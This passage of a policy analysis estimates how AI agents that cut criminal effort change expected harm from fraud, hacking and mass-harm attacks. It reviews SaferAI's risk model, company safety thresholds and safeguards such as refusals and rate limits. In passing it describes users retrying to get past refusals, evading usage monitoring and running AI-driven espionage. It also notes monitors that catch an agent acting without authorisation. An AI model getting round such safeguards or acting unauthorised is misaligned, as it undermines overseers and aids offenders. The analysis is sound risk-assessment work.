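| 2. Identities and accounts | Partly (J) | Probably (J) | Partly (J) | Yes, but it wears off (M) |
| 3. Labour of persuasion | Less and less (J) | Probably (J) | Largely (M) | Hardly (J) |
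| **Intrusion** | | | | |
| 1. Avoiding detection | Probably (J) | Somewhat (M) | Not so far (J) | Yes (J) |
| 2. Turning access into money | Yes, if the motive is profit (M) | Not so far (M) | Hardly (J) | Yes, if victims refuse to pay (M) |
| 3. Skill and labour | Less and less (J) | Probably (J) | Largely (M) | Partly (J) |
| **Physical mass harm** | | | | |
| 1. Materials and facilities | Yes (J) | Probably (J) | Hardly (J) | Yes (J) |
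| 2. Hands-on skill | Yes (M) | Unknown | Slightly, if at all (M) | Hardly (J) |
| 3. Knowledge and planning | Less and less (J) | Unknown | Largely (M) | Partly (J) |

For fraud, the most important obstacle is moving the money, because it does reasonably well on all four tests. However, the measurements of this bottleneck are old, and professional money laundering has grown enormously since then. If agents also make money mules easy to recruit, identity checks on new accounts could become the more important obstacle.

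For intrusion, detection comes first because it can stop both ransomware gangs and spies. The evidence that intruders respond to it comes from the warning banners described earlier, which only shortened their visits. Payment comes second because spies don't need their victims to pay them, and although the ransomware figures show that gangs cannot turn every break-in into income, the gangs kept attacking as their income per attack fell. Skill comes last because agents have now completed difficult attacks on test networks, although those networks had no security team.

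The ranking for physical mass harm depends most on judgement, because such attacks are too rare to measure how the number of attempts responds to effort. Access to materials ranks above hands-on skill because some novices succeeded when researchers gave them a laboratory, whether or not they also had a language model. The closest evidence that access matters is the fall in British suicides after domestic gas stopped being poisonous. That case involved impulsive acts by individuals, whereas an attacker who plans for months has time to look for another source.

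## Estimating the change in expected harm

Ranking the obstacles does not say how much harm agents add when they remove one. The usual way to estimate that is to split the yearly harm from one kind of crime into four factors:

$$H = N \times A \times p \times L$$

N is the number of actors, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the average harm from each success. The result, H, is expected harm, an average over all the ways the year could turn out, so the harm in any actual year may be much higher or lower.

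Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, recommend this approach for AI misuse. They work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk, and adapted the method from industries such as nuclear power. They favour numbers partly because a numerical prediction is much easier to refute than a prediction of "significant" uplift. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses barely change, its makers know they have to revise it.

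### Where effort enters

| Component of effort | Factors it mainly affects | Likely change when an agent takes over the work |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and time | Attempts | Each offender makes more of them |
| Skill | Actors, success | More people can try, and a given attempt may work more often |
| Accomplices | Actors, attempts | People who could not recruit a team can act alone |
| Hesitation | Actors, attempts | Fewer people give up before or between attempts |
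| Money, identities and materials | Success, harm | Little, unless the agent can find someone to supply them |

Using agents to carry out attempts can raise the first two factors while lowering the averages for the other two. Newcomers are probably less capable than established offenders, so more of their attempts fail. When attempts take little effort, offenders also try less promising targets. In the earlier example based on Herley's model, the share of approaches that succeeded fell sharply for this reason. The additional victims may also have less money to lose, which would lower the average harm.

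These falls are not certain. A more capable agent may succeed more often against the same target, and a fraud group with more willing victims than bank accounts can choose the richest victims. Crime can also rise even if the success rate falls, as the number of victims did in the Herley example.

An estimate also has to define a successful attack. In SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small firms, an attack succeeds once the attackers have stolen and locked the data, whether or not the victim pays. Without AI, each successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, including the 70% of victims who pay nothing. If every victim refused to pay, the harm per successful attack would fall by only a fifth, so refusals would have to discourage attacks to reduce total harm much further.

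### SaferAI's study of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the four factors to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. It first estimates each factor without AI, mostly from industry, police and government figures. It then estimates how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to AI that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. The problems come from two benchmarks, Cybench, which uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

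No data connect scores on these benchmarks to numbers of crimes, so the researchers relied on judgement. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part made estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For each number, the experts gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, then discussed their differences and estimated again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*.

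For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different specialists. They also ran these simulated experts on the small-firm scenario for comparison. To combine the estimates, a computer repeatedly drew a value for each factor from one expert's ranges and multiplied the values together.

Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of late 2025. It fell for ransomware attacks on large companies and for espionage, where the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The fall is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. The espionage result is also hard to reconcile with the campaign that Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier, in which a state-sponsored group used AI to do most of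 its work.

The factor that contributed most varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per actor. The researchers measured each factor's contribution by the logarithm of its multiplier, because multiplying the multipliers adds their logarithms.

Human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the problems the AI could solve. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected total harm to rise much more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as much.

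### Some actual multipliers

The study gives detailed figures for the small-firm scenario. The figures with AI come from the simulated experts, so they are probably low. The table shows the most likely values, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets. The chance of success is the product of the most likely values for each technical step.

| Factor | Without AI | With late-2025 AI | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
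|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 ($0.3–1.5 million) | $703,000 ($0.3–1.8 million) | $761,000 ($0.4–1.5 million) |

With late-2025 AI, the multipliers are therefore about 1.2 for groups, 1.1 for attempts, 1.7 for success and 1.1 for recovery cost. Multiplied together, they give yearly recovery costs of about 2.4 times the baseline. With AI that solves both benchmarks, yearly recovery costs are 5.7 times the baseline.

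The ranges overlap so much that neither figure is reliable. For late-2025 AI, the simulated total yearly harm from this one scenario ranged from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a nearly 200-fold difference. SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incidents, and it advises against using the numbers directly for decisions.

The middle column is based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a coding agent built on OpenAI's o3, both now more than a year old. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models solved about 93% of Cybench by July 2026, so the last column was by then barely hypothetical for that one of the two benchmarks.

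The multiplier for attempts looks too low for AI agents. Murray and colleagues based the figure of 200 attempts largely on labour. They assumed that six people in a group of ten work on attacks and that an average attempt takes one person about five days. This would allow six attempts a week, which they halved because a small group would struggle to manage so many. That gives about 150 a year, and they settled on 200 after also considering past attacks. If labour were the only limit, an 8% rise in attempts would mean that AI had taken over just 7% of the work, whereas Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work in the espionage campaign.

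The simulated experts expected such a small rise because more attacks need more infrastructure and attract more police attention. Some of the human experts also doubted that groups would want to risk that attention, while others thought AI would greatly speed up the most time-consuming parts. The second view seems more plausible for agents that carry out whole attacks, at least until detection or another bottleneck limits the number of attempts.

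### Multiplying factors or asking for the total

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argued that experts would do better to estimate the total damage directly. Attacks may increase steeply once they become very profitable, and defenders spend more when they are losing too much money. Experts can account for these reactions when they estimate the total, but the equation leaves them out. SaferAI's researchers agreed that this was a weakness, but replied that narrow questions are easier to answer and that experts who give only a total may each be imagining a different scenario.

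The commenter pointed out in reply that if experts agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and a fixed equation hides that disagreement.

The case for separating the factors is still strong for AI agents, because the evidence about them comes from different sources. Experiments can measure how often an agent succeeds, but only crime data can show whether more people are offending. Asking for a direct estimate of the total as well would be a useful check, since a large gap between the two answers would suggest that the equation leaves something out.

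### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people commit a certain kind of fraud, each makes 10 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is then 100 successful frauds and $5 million in losses a year.

Agents then become available. The number of actors rises by 30%, and each makes five times as many attempts. The chance of success falls to 80% of its former level, and the harm per success falls to 70% of its former level.

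| Factor | Before | Multiplier | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1,000 | 1.3 | 1,300 |
| Attempts per actor | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Harm per success | $50,000 | 0.7 | $35,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $5 million | 3.64 | $18.2 million |

Attempts rise from 10,000 to 65,000, successes rise from 100 to 520, and harm rises by $13.2 million. Reporting only the increase in attempts would give a multiplier of 6.5, almost twice the multiplier for harm.

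If 30% of the increase replaces equally harmful older offences, the net rise is 70% of $13.2 million, or $9.24 million.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Low value | Net rise | High value | Net rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | × 1 | $6.3 million | × 3 | $25.9 million |
| Attempts per actor | × 2 | $1.6 million | × 20 | $47.5 million |
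| Chance of success | × 0.4 | $2.9 million | × 1.6 | $22.0 million |
| Harm per success | × 0.35 | $2.9 million | × 1.4 | $22.0 million |
| Moved share | 90% | $1.3 million | 0% | $13.2 million |

Doubling any of the four factors has the same effect, so the number of attempts matters most because it is the most uncertain: an agent might double it or multiply it by 20. If attempts rose by less than about 37%, total harm would fall, because the lower success rate and smaller losses would outweigh the extra actors and attempts. The moved share can remove nearly all of a rise in harm, but it cannot turn the rise into a fall unless it exceeds 100%.

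Changing one input at a time is somewhat misleading because the inputs depend on one another. In this example, the success rate and average loss fall largely because offenders make so many more attempts on poorer targets. If attempts only doubled, both would probably fall less, and the net rise would be more than $1.6 million.

Dependence between the factors also affects the average. Suppose agents are equally likely to be very good or poor at this fraud. If they are very good, attempts rise ninefold and the success rate is 1.4 times its old level. If they are poor, attempts stay the same and the success rate falls to 0.2 of its old level. The average multipliers are still 5 and 0.8, whose product is 4, but the two possible products are 12.6 and 0.2, which average 6.4. Expected harm is then $29.1 million rather than $18.2 million. SaferAI's models leave out this effect because they treat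 the factors as independent.

### Heavy tails

In many kinds of crime, a few offences cause much of the harm, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes cyberattacks this way and adds that the risk is concentrated among a few highly capable attackers.

As an illustration, Anterola and colleagues divide an estimated $500 billion of yearly cybercrime damage among ten kinds of attack. The four most sophisticated kinds account for about 3,300 of the 103 million attempts (0.003%) but $90 billion of the damage (18%). They chose these numbers to add up to the total, so the split is an assumption.

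When the distribution of harm has a heavy tail, rare disasters can account for most of the expected harm even if none appears in the data. Suppose that, in the worked example, one success in 10,000 causes a disaster costing $1 billion, perhaps because the victim runs a payment system. With 100 successes a year, disasters add $10 million to the expected yearly harm. With 520 successes, they add $52 million, almost three times as much as all the ordinary frauds, yet there is a 59% chance of going ten years without a disaster. If the true rate were one in 100,000, disasters would add only $5.2 million. Ten years of records could not reliably distinguish these two rates.

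The SaferAI experts estimated averages and the uncertainty around them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to allow for rare extremes in such estimates, and suggest modelling the extremes separately. They also note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount.

### Attempts that succeed or fail together

If the 65,000 attempts in the worked example were independent, the number of successes would nearly always be between about 475 and 565. Attempts by human offenders are fairly close to independent, since offenders have different skills and make different mistakes. Agents built on the same model, however, may all fail against the same defence or all exploit the same weakness.

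Suppose that the agents' method fails completely in nine years out of ten and succeeds in 8% of attempts in the tenth. Successes still average 520 a year over the long run, so expected harm is still $18.2 million a year. But the harm is now $182 million in one year and nothing in the others. Banks and police that can handle 520 victims a year may be unable to help 5,200 in a single year, in which case each victim would probably lose more. Correlation would then raise the expected harm as well as its variability.

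As with refusals, correlation can also help defenders, because blocking one method may stop every agent that depends on it.

### Defenders' agents

Defenders can use the same agents to find flaws, filter messages and investigate alerts. In the worked example, they would have to stop about 73% of the frauds that would otherwise succeed to bring harm back to $5 million. If they stopped half, harm would still be $9.1 million.

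SaferAI holds defences constant in its models because it thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Anterola and colleagues at first did the same, and estimated that a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of damage a year, about 14% of the $500 billion baseline. Nearly three quarters of the added damage came from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, against which they think defenders' AI is most advanced. If defenders prevented half of the added damage from these crimes, the overall increase would fall to $43.1 billion, or to $30.7 billion if they prevented three quarters.

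All the values in that model are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method. The added damage scales with the baseline, whose 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the same assumptions would give about $14 billion to $136 billion before accounting for any defence. The calculation is most useful for showing that defenders' progress against common crimes could greatly reduce the total, but would leave about $18 billion from more sophisticated attacks.

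Defensive use can also have side effects. The commenter on SaferAI's summary pointed out that large-scale searches for flaws could make things worse if organisations cannot install the fixes quickly enough. The automated attack system that Google described exploited the delay in installing fixes.

Whether to subtract the defenders' gains depends on what the estimate is for. An estimate of how much agents help offenders should leave those gains out. A company deciding whether to release a model should include them, because withholding the model also keeps it from defenders.

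### What criminology can and cannot supply

Criminology most firmly supports the direction of the change, with evidence that offending rises when it takes less effort and people know that it does. This evidence is relevant to the number of actors and attempts, but it is less informative about how often attempts succeed and how much harm they do, because police records mostly count successful crimes and leave out many failed ones.

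It can also provide a rough check on the size of a predicted increase. In the worked example, successes rise by a factor of 5.2, somewhat less than the 7.55 for Hyundai and Kia thefts after the videos, so an increase of that size is not far-fetched. A forecast of a fiftyfold rise would be outside the range of those cases and would need other evidence.

The moved share has ranged from about zero to 100% in past cases, but the offenders' motives and the available substitutes suggest which end to expect. A forecaster could reasonably use 10–40% for an impulsive offence and a much higher figure for an established fraud syndicate that only replaces its staff with AI. These figures are judgements.

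No past case shows what happens when effort falls almost to zero, and the elasticities calculated earlier are too uncertain to extend that far. The equation may also fail, because it assumes that people make the attempts. Anterola and colleagues warn that once agents operate autonomously at machine speed, the volume of attacks may depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many attackers there are. Computing power, accounts, targets and detection would then limit the number of attacks, and the number of people willing to offend would be a poor predictor of it.

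Rare catastrophes are a different problem because there are too few to count. Murray and colleagues mention in their methods paper that the absence of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk. Suppose a certain kind of attack has not happened in 50 years. If the yearly chance had been constant at 6%, there would have been only a 5% chance of such a long gap, so the true figure is probably lower. But it could be 3% or 0.003%. If the attack would kill 100,000 people, the expected deaths per year would be 3,000 at the higher figure and three at the lower. Agents that doubled the chance would therefore add either 3,000 or three expected deaths a year, and we cannot tell from the historical record which is closer to the truth.

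## What misuse risk assessments should measure

AI companies can measure some of what is missing from crime records, because they can test an agent before release and monitor how people use it afterwards. The leading developers have each published a safety framework that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and lists the safeguards the company will apply when a model reaches them, but few of these thresholds directly concern human effort.

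### What the thresholds measure

A misuse threshold can be based on what the model can do, how much it helps novices, how many attacks it makes possible, or how much harm it is likely to add. The table sorts the main thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) by these measures.

| Company and risk | A model reaches the threshold if it... | Basis |
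|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical (High) | gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Novice uplift |
| OpenAI, cyber (High) | removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Capability, because of volume |
| OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | can attack well-defended systems without human guidance | Capability |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Expected harm |
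| Google, cyber | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Expected harm |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | significantly helps people with basic technical training | Novice uplift |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | can replace scarce specialists in a well-funded team | Expert skill |

OpenAI's High threshold for cyber comes closest to addressing effort. It applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI's stated worry is a larger volume of existing attacks. But both of its examples involve automating technical work, either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws. If a ransomware gang is limited by how many victims pay, a model could meet this threshold without removing the gang's bottleneck.

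OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, after early tests suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to monitoring, alignment and security, mostly during training, but no new ways to measure misuse.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves companies to define their own risk levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with the code and a Californian law, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. For cyberattacks and weapons, it counts "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" as a risk in itself. Its middle risk level for cyberattacks covers models that give small organisations substantial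 uplift, for example by increasing the volume of existing attacks.

### High bars and different baselines

These frameworks mostly leave out the crimes in which agents save the most labour. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Its 2026 framework has a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If agents defrauded 400,000 people of $5,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion in total, but no single incident would come close to that threshold. Google has added a level for harm that is significant but not severe, but among misuse risks it so far applies only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies ban fraudsters under their usage policies, but those policies don't require them to estimate how much fraud a new model will add.

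The companies also measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one using the tools available in 2021, and Google compares against a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons. If 2% of novices succeed at a task without AI, 5% succeed with a 2023 model, and 6% succeed with a new model, then the new model triples the success rate compared with no AI and raises it by a fifth compared with the 2023 model. An early baseline is better for estimating how much harm AI adds in total, while a recent one is better for deciding whether to release a particular model.

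One passage in OpenAI's 2025 framework does take effort into account. To decide which risks to track, the company asks whether an outcome was already possible without advanced AI "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An old crime can therefore count as a new risk if AI makes it much cheaper or lets different people commit it.

### From thresholds to expected harm

Because the thresholds use different units, outsiders cannot tell whether one company's rule is stricter than another's. Anterola and colleagues propose converting them all into expected added harm per year, using a version of the four-factor model. They found this feasible for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too limited to support an estimate. They also note that Anthropic dropped cyber from its list of thresholds in February 2026, although it still tests for cyber capabilities.

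Their method multiplies the estimated harm by a factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 for public access through a company's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be higher than 1 if the weights are released, because users can then remove the safeguards. They estimated that a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of damage a year with public access, so restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added damage below $1 billion. Their range for the baseline is wide, so that target could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 7%.

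The $1 billion figure comes from the Californian law, where it refers to a single incident rather than a yearly total, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They offer 1.5% as a target for auditors and do not suggest that any company has reached it. To check whether a company has, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often users evade monitoring, and how often criminals take over approved accounts. Companies rarely publish these figures.

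The same researchers propose a minimum threshold for every company, based on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network described earlier. Stronger safeguards would apply once a model's rate of completing the whole attack, with a fixed computing budget, was distinguishable from zero. A single lucky run could trigger them. The researchers try to prevent this by using the lower end of a confidence interval, but with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. The test can also miss a real ability, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail ten runs in a row 60% of the time. Leading models have since solved harder networks, so the proposed higher levels, such as attacking well-defended targets without help, are now more relevant to them.

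### What a test of novices misses

Several thresholds depend on whether a novice can succeed with the model's help. Researchers can test this by giving some novices the model and others only ordinary tools. But such a trial measures only one of the four factors, the chance of success, and usually on a task the researchers chose. The following invented example shows how much such a trial can leave out.

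| | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| People who start preparing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who give up before any attempt | 80% | 40% |
| Attempts by each person who continues | 2 | 10 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 5% | 2% |
| Successful offences | 20 | 120 |

The success rate falls because, when attempts take little effort, less promising targets become worth attacking. A trial that gave both groups the same target and kept everyone working to the end might find a 5% success rate in both, and so no uplift. Successful offences outside the trial would still rise sixfold, because fewer people would give up and each person who continued would make more attempts.

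Testing whether a novice can succeed at all is much more useful for attacks that could kill many people than for fraud and most hacking, because one successful mass killing could matter more than thousands of failed attempts. The test is a poor guide to the risk from fraud and most hacking, and it also leaves out skilled offenders, who may become far more productive.

### Human minutes and decision points

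The most direct measure of how much effort an agent removes is the human time needed for each successful attempt. Testers can have people of different skill levels use an agent to carry out a simulated offence from start to finish, and record how long each person actively works and every point at which the agent cannot continue without them. The measure must include time spent on failed attempts. If 20 runs take 15 minutes of human work each and five succeed, each success takes 60 minutes. If the same offence takes 40 hours without an agent, one person can now complete up to 40 times as many, provided nothing else limits them.

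Assessments should count minutes of human effort and human decisions separately, because a decision that takes two seconds may be the point where someone would have stopped. They should also record what kinds of decisions people make. In an espionage operation that Anthropic linked to Russia, agents rebuilt the group's tools whenever security products detected them, and people stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. The people still directed the operation, but they no longer had to respond to each setback.

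This measure could overstate the danger of an agent if the testers are experts at running agents, or if the simulation leaves out slow steps such as moving the money. It could understate the danger if testers check the agent's work more carefully than an offender would. Running the test with several kinds of user and publishing the range of results would help.

### How many people give up

Researchers could measure drop-out by giving volunteers a long, tedious and harmless task that resembles the work involved in an offence, such as keeping up dozens of conversations with actors who know about the study. They would give a random half of the volunteers an agent, and let anyone stop at any time and keep the money they had earned. They would record the share of each group still working after each day or week.

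Existing trials could report more about drop-out with little extra work. Suppose each group in a trial has 100 people. With the agent, everyone finishes and 20 succeed. Without it, 50 people quit and 10 of the other 50 succeed. Among those who finish, the success rate is 20% in both groups, so the agent seems useless. Among everyone who started, the rate is 20% with the agent and 10% without it. Researchers should therefore publish both rates, along with when people left and why.

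The weakness of such a study is that volunteers' motives differ from those of real offenders. A volunteer may quit because the pay is low, whereas an angry former partner or an indebted fraudster might carry on. Volunteers also face no risk of arrest and have no reason to feel guilty about a harmless task. The trial would therefore measure how much an agent reduces boredom better than how many crimes it would add. Repeating it with higher pay would show whether the agent's help makes less difference to people with a stronger motive.

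### Cost per attempt against existing tools

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed judging AI's contribution to cyberattacks by how much it lowers the attacker's costs at each stage. The stages should be assessed separately because a large percentage saving on a cheap stage barely reduces the total cost. Suppose an intrusion costs $10,000, including $500 to research the target and $6,000 to get past its defences. An agent that makes the research 90% cheaper saves $450, while one that halves the cost of getting past the defences saves $3,000.

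To measure the total cost per success, testers would run the agent and the best existing alternative against the same simulated targets. That alternative might be a ready-made tool, a hired specialist or a worker doing the task manually. The cost should include computing, accounts, human time and failed attempts. If an agent's attempt costs $50 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $500. A specialist who charges $2,000 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $4,000 per success, despite being five times as reliable.

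List prices can overstate or understate what an attack would cost. Anthropic described a case in which criminals used a stolen access key to run AI attacks on other organisations for about three weeks, so the computing cost them nothing. But a cheap attempt on a test network may trigger alarms that would end the operation on a real one. Prices also fall quickly, so a company should repeat the estimate for as long as the model is available.

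### A bottleneck check for each crime script

Saving effort matters only if it affects what limits the offence, so an assessment should include a crime script, a step-by-step account of how the offence is committed, for each offence it covers. OpenAI already does part of this by testing whether its models can help at each of five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. For crime more broadly, the UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* also covers part of it. It describes identifying the critical stages at which AI could make offenders more successful, and how AI could extend their attempts to more targets.

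The assessor still needs to estimate capacity, meaning how many offences a typical group can handle at each step in a month, with and without the agent. Bank fraud teams, police and former offenders could inform these estimates. The step with the lowest capacity without the agent is the present bottleneck, and the estimates with the agent show where the bottleneck would move. The assessor could then check the result against real disruptions. If banks close half of the accounts that fraudsters use and completed frauds hardly fall, accounts were probably not the bottleneck.

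A check like this can give false reassurance. Offenders may widen the bottleneck, as money launderers have done with cryptocurrency, or use a different script that avoids it. Estimates of criminal capacity are also rough, and two steps may have nearly the same limit. If a group can persuade 30 victims a month and launder payments from 25, a 20% error in either number could change which step appears to be the bottleneck. Assessors should report the two or three steps with the lowest limits, and repeat the check when the market for any of them changes.

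### New and moved offences after release

No test before release can show how many offences are additional. A company could help researchers estimate the number by opening access in stages, for example to some countries before others, so that researchers can compare crime in the two groups. Suppose that in the countries with early access, frauds run by agents rise from none to 1,000, while other frauds fall from 5,000 to 4,300. In the countries still waiting, other frauds fall from 5,000 to 4,900. Other frauds fall by 600 more in the countries with early access, which suggests that 600 of the 1,000 frauds run by agents replaced other frauds and 400 are additional.

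The stages would have to last much longer than they do now. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying customers were due to get the model only days after a first group of organisations. Crime surveys cannot detect a change in that time. Waiting several months would delay the model's benefits for everyone in the second group, which may be acceptable for its riskiest abilities but not for the whole model.

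Fraudsters work across borders, so early access to AI agents in one country could raise fraud in another and make a comparison between the two useless. Grouping offences by the offender's location would be better, but investigators often do not know it. Victims may not know whether they were talking to an AI, so surveys should measure all fraud, including unreported fraud, rather than ask victims to identify the AI cases.

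Usage records can fill some of the gaps. The UK AI Security Institute analyses anonymised records to find patterns of misuse and ways around safeguards. These records show what people attempted, but not what they would have done without the model. Interviews with convicted offenders could help answer that, although people who are caught may be less skilled than those who are not.

### Safeguards that put the effort back

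If agents add harm by removing effort, companies can try to make offenders work harder again. Identity checks make each account more expensive and increase its owner's risk of arrest. Rate limits force offenders who make many attempts to use many accounts. If a service lets each account contact 50 strangers a day, someone who wants to contact 5,000 in a day needs 100 accounts. At $80 per false identity, those accounts cost $8,000, and the offender has to pay again whenever the company closes them. Rate limits do little to stop someone planning a single devastating attack.

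Tiered access reserves the most dangerous abilities for users the developer has vetted. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and a wider group of defenders would get access later. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher-risk. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous biology.

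Refusals also add effort, and companies could report how much. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent chance of success, a user would need an average of about 12 tries with Astra and 2.4 with the older model. Real tries are not independent, because people learn which wording works and companies learn which accounts to watch. The number of hours testers need to get a harmful task completed would be a more useful measure.

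Companies can also require a person to confirm important actions. OpenAI already does something similar for a different purpose. When its monitors suspect that Astra is acting without authorisation, users of some products may have to review the action before the agent continues. Even unthinking approval takes time, which slows offences that depend on volume. At ten seconds each, 10,000 approvals take 28 hours, while an honest user who approves 20 actions a day loses about three minutes. The check has to be one that only a person can pass, because otherwise the offender can program another agent to click "approve".

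### The cost to honest users

Nearly everyone who goes through these checks is honest. Suppose a service has 100 million users, one in 10,000 is an offender, and a five-minute identity check stops half of the offenders. Checking everyone takes 8.3 million hours, or about 1,700 hours for each offender stopped. If the company checks only the 1% of users who want the service's riskiest abilities, and all the offenders are among them, the time per offender stopped falls to about 17 hours. This is a strong argument for attaching checks to particular abilities rather than to the whole service.

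Identity checks can exclude legitimate users as well as delay them. Some people have no accepted identity document, and a dissident or an abuse victim may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Limits on cyber tools also hinder defenders, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits would block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI also warned that its checks might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

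Companies could run a sample of legitimate tasks through their safeguards and record how many the safeguards delay or block. A safeguard that stops 90% of misuse but also half of defensive work may leave society worse off, especially if attackers can get help elsewhere.

### The displacement objection

All three companies accept that users may turn to a rival, and this affects what they promise. When Google judges the remaining risk, it considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models, because a release adds little danger if an equally capable model is already available with weaker protection. Anthropic commits to some safeguards whatever its competitors do, and recommends others for the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow them alone. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must find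 that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

This reasoning is sound for a single release but can become circular. If each company treats the other's model as part of the background risk, both can conclude that their own safeguards achieve little, even though the two companies' safeguards together might prevent most of the misuse. OpenAI's last condition limits this, but two companies could still take turns lowering their safeguards.

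A company that relies on the displacement argument should therefore have to support it with measurements. It could run the tests of human time and cost per success on the rival model, with that model's safeguards in place. If an offence takes one hour of human work with the company's own agent and ten hours with the best substitute, refusing still adds nine hours of work for a user who switches.

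### Hardening payments and targets instead

Some of the effort spent on restricting AI might do more good if it went into securing payments and software. Stronger payment checks work against a fraudster who uses any model, including an open-weight one on a private computer, and they strengthen the obstacle that ranked first for fraud. Better-protected software does the same for intrusion. Neither measure requires a company to guess the intentions of millions of users. Google makes a related argument when it recommends only moderate protection against the theft of models with dangerous cyber abilities, because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage.

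The main difficulty with hardening is that it takes a long time. Immobilisers and the Hyundai update both spread slowly, whereas an AI company can change its access rules in a day. Payment checks also do nothing to stop espionage, sexualised images or attacks meant to kill. A bank that holds every first payment to a new recipient for a day will stop some frauds, but it will also delay rent deposits and emergency transfers. It may also be unfair to make banks and software users pay to contain a risk that AI companies create.

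Restrictions on AI can therefore allow time for hardening, but how much to spend on each depends on its cost per offence prevented. The Dutch immobiliser figures imply a cost of about €1,700 per theft prevented, after allowing for displacement. No comparable figure seems to exist for any AI safeguard. Calculating one would require knowing the safeguard's cost to honest users, the share of offenders who get equally good help elsewhere, and the number of offences each of the remaining offenders would have committed.
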